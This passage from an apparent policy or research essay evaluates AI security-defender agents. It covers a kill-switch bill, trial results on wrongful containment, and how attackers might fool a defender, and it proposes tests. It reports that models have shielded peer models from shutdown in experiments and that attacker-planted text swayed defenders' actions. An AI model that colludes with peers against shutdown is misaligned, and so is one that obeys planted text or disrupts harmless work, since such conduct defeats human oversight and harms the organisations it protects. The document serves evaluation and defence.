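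The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the intrusion began inside a test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by covering any test that affects an outsider's systems.

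The invented company is too small for the bill to cover, but if its defender ran on a covered model, a shutdown order would disable the defender too, perhaps during the outbreak that had prompted the order. The company would need fixed rules or another developer's model to fall back on.

Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, but at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's separate kill-switch bill in September, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

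### Trials without power to act

The safest first test is to let the defender watch real activity and record what it would have done. Boboila and colleagues did this during a live attack on a practice network, giving GPT-4o mini the raw security records. The model proposed 469 actions, of which 18 were correct. Carrying them out would have disabled the defender almost at once, because 313 would have isolated its own machine. Five would have deleted an account on which the network's certificate system depended.

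The protected list in the illustration would have blocked those 318 actions, raising the share of correct actions from 3.8% to about 12%, which is still far too low. Better evidence helped much more. When ordinary software first grouped the records by user and identified the specific account or certificate involved, the same model proposed four actions and all were correct. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also failed on the raw records, with no correct action in 20 attempts. Newer models may do better, but a company shouldn't assume so without running the same trial.

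The full BlueSTAR system, now with real power to act, then faced seven kinds of attack. Fixed rules alone were enough for the attacks with clear signs. In two of the harder attacks, rules alone failed to protect any of the files the attackers wanted, while rules combined with a language model protected all of them in each of three runs.

A trial in which the defender can only propose actions can't show how a target would respond to being stopped. Its total number of proposals can also be misleading, because the defender may keep repeating a proposal that has no effect.

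### Harmless lookalikes and restraint

Every PocketAgents trial contained an attack, so the trials can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. A useful test also needs harmless activity that looks hostile. Canale's simulation includes nightly backups, product launches, new software and engineers responding to incidents, all labeled so that every false alarm has a known cause. The test could also include the invented company's own security team's tools, which look more like an attack than almost anything else on the network.

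Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested restraint directly. Four models responded to simulated intrusions in 40 episodes each, with 15 steps to investigate and act while the attacker kept advancing. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often stopped harmless things as well. The last column below divides the third by the second:

| Model | Episodes in which it contained something | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Wrongful share of the episodes in which it acted |
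|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partially calibrated because it investigated for longer and had the fewest wrongful containments. But the last column suggests that, although it acted less often, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to target something harmless when it did act. Across the four models, only 38% to 54% of containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. Plausible text planted by the attacker influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. These models are no longer the best available. Every episode also contained a real attack, so the results don't show how often the models would act when there was none.

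The scoring of such tests deserves as much attention as the results. OpenSec's overall reward was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the fewest wrongful episodes, partly because missing an attack cost nothing directly and the penalties for wrongful actions had a cap. BlueSTAR's score is:

*P* × *M* × (1 − 0.2 × *D*)

*P* falls as the attacker gains access, *M* falls as important systems are harmed, and *D* measures disruption to machines where the attacker was not present. Even a defender that isolated every clean machine would lose at most a fifth of its score. A hospital that chose its defender by this score could end up with a very disruptive one, though the score may suit a research comparison.

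### Drills and peers

The reviewers need testing too. In a drill, the company could mix 20 wrong recommendations with 80 right ones and give reviewers a minute for each. Someone who approved everything would be right 80% of the time, so the company should measure how many of the 20 wrong ones reviewers catch. In some drills, it should also cut off the reviewers' usual accounts and network, then time how long they take to switch off the defender and restore a wrongly paused agent.

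Because models have protected other models from shutdown in experiments, the company should also check that its defender will stop a peer. Testers could show the defender the same hostile conduct by an agent of its own model family, an agent of another family and an ordinary script, with and without a record of past cooperation. If its verdicts differed, that would reveal favouritism. Testers would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model. Once the defender passes, the company should extend its power in stages, starting with agents whose work can wait.

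### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the defender wrongly shuts down harmless sessions at an unknown rate *r*. The chance of no wrongful shutdown in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this equals 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials with no wrongful shutdown, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials if none ends in a wrongful shutdown, and about 474,000 if one does.

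Small samples prove very little by this standard. All four of BlueSTAR's actions were correct, but the error rate could still be as high as 53%. All 13 blocks in PocketAgents hit the right target, which leaves a possible error rate of up to 21%. Even if a defender stopped its peer in all 60 of 60 tests, it could still refuse up to 5% of the time.

A busy company can collect 300,000 trials quickly. The invented company runs that many sessions in about seven hours, and if the defender has no power to act, people need to check only the sessions it would have stopped. But many sessions are the same job running again, so they are far from independent. If there are only 500 distinct kinds of job, the evidence may be worth little more than 500 trials, which gives a bound of 0.6%.

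The bound also assumes that future sessions will resemble the tested ones, which won't hold against an attacker who adapts. If one pattern of activity in 100,000 fools the defender, ordinary users will almost never produce it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. An attacker with a copy of the defender's model can search for such a pattern in private. More clean trials with ordinary sessions would not help, because the attacker is looking for patterns those trials missed.

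Canale's results show that detection can fall sharply even when attackers don't deliberately adapt. A complete system with Gemini 4 as its last stage detected 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of kinds its designers had not used in tuning. With the fixed policy in place, an adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it tried to disguise. This is encouraging, but seven failures are compatible with an attacker success rate of up to 35%. The attackers in the BlueSTAR trials switched methods when blocked, but did not study the defender and change their strategy.

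The company should therefore hire people to attack the defender, give them its specification and a copy of its model, and record how much effort they need to cause a wrongful shutdown or get a hostile agent past it. When the opponent chooses the cases, this effort is more informative than a failure rate. The limits in the specification don't depend on the defender's judgement, so if a separate program enforces them, an attacker who completely fooled the defender could still cause only 100 wrongful pauses an hour, costing about $20,000, before a manager was called. That figure holds only if the list of protected systems is complete.
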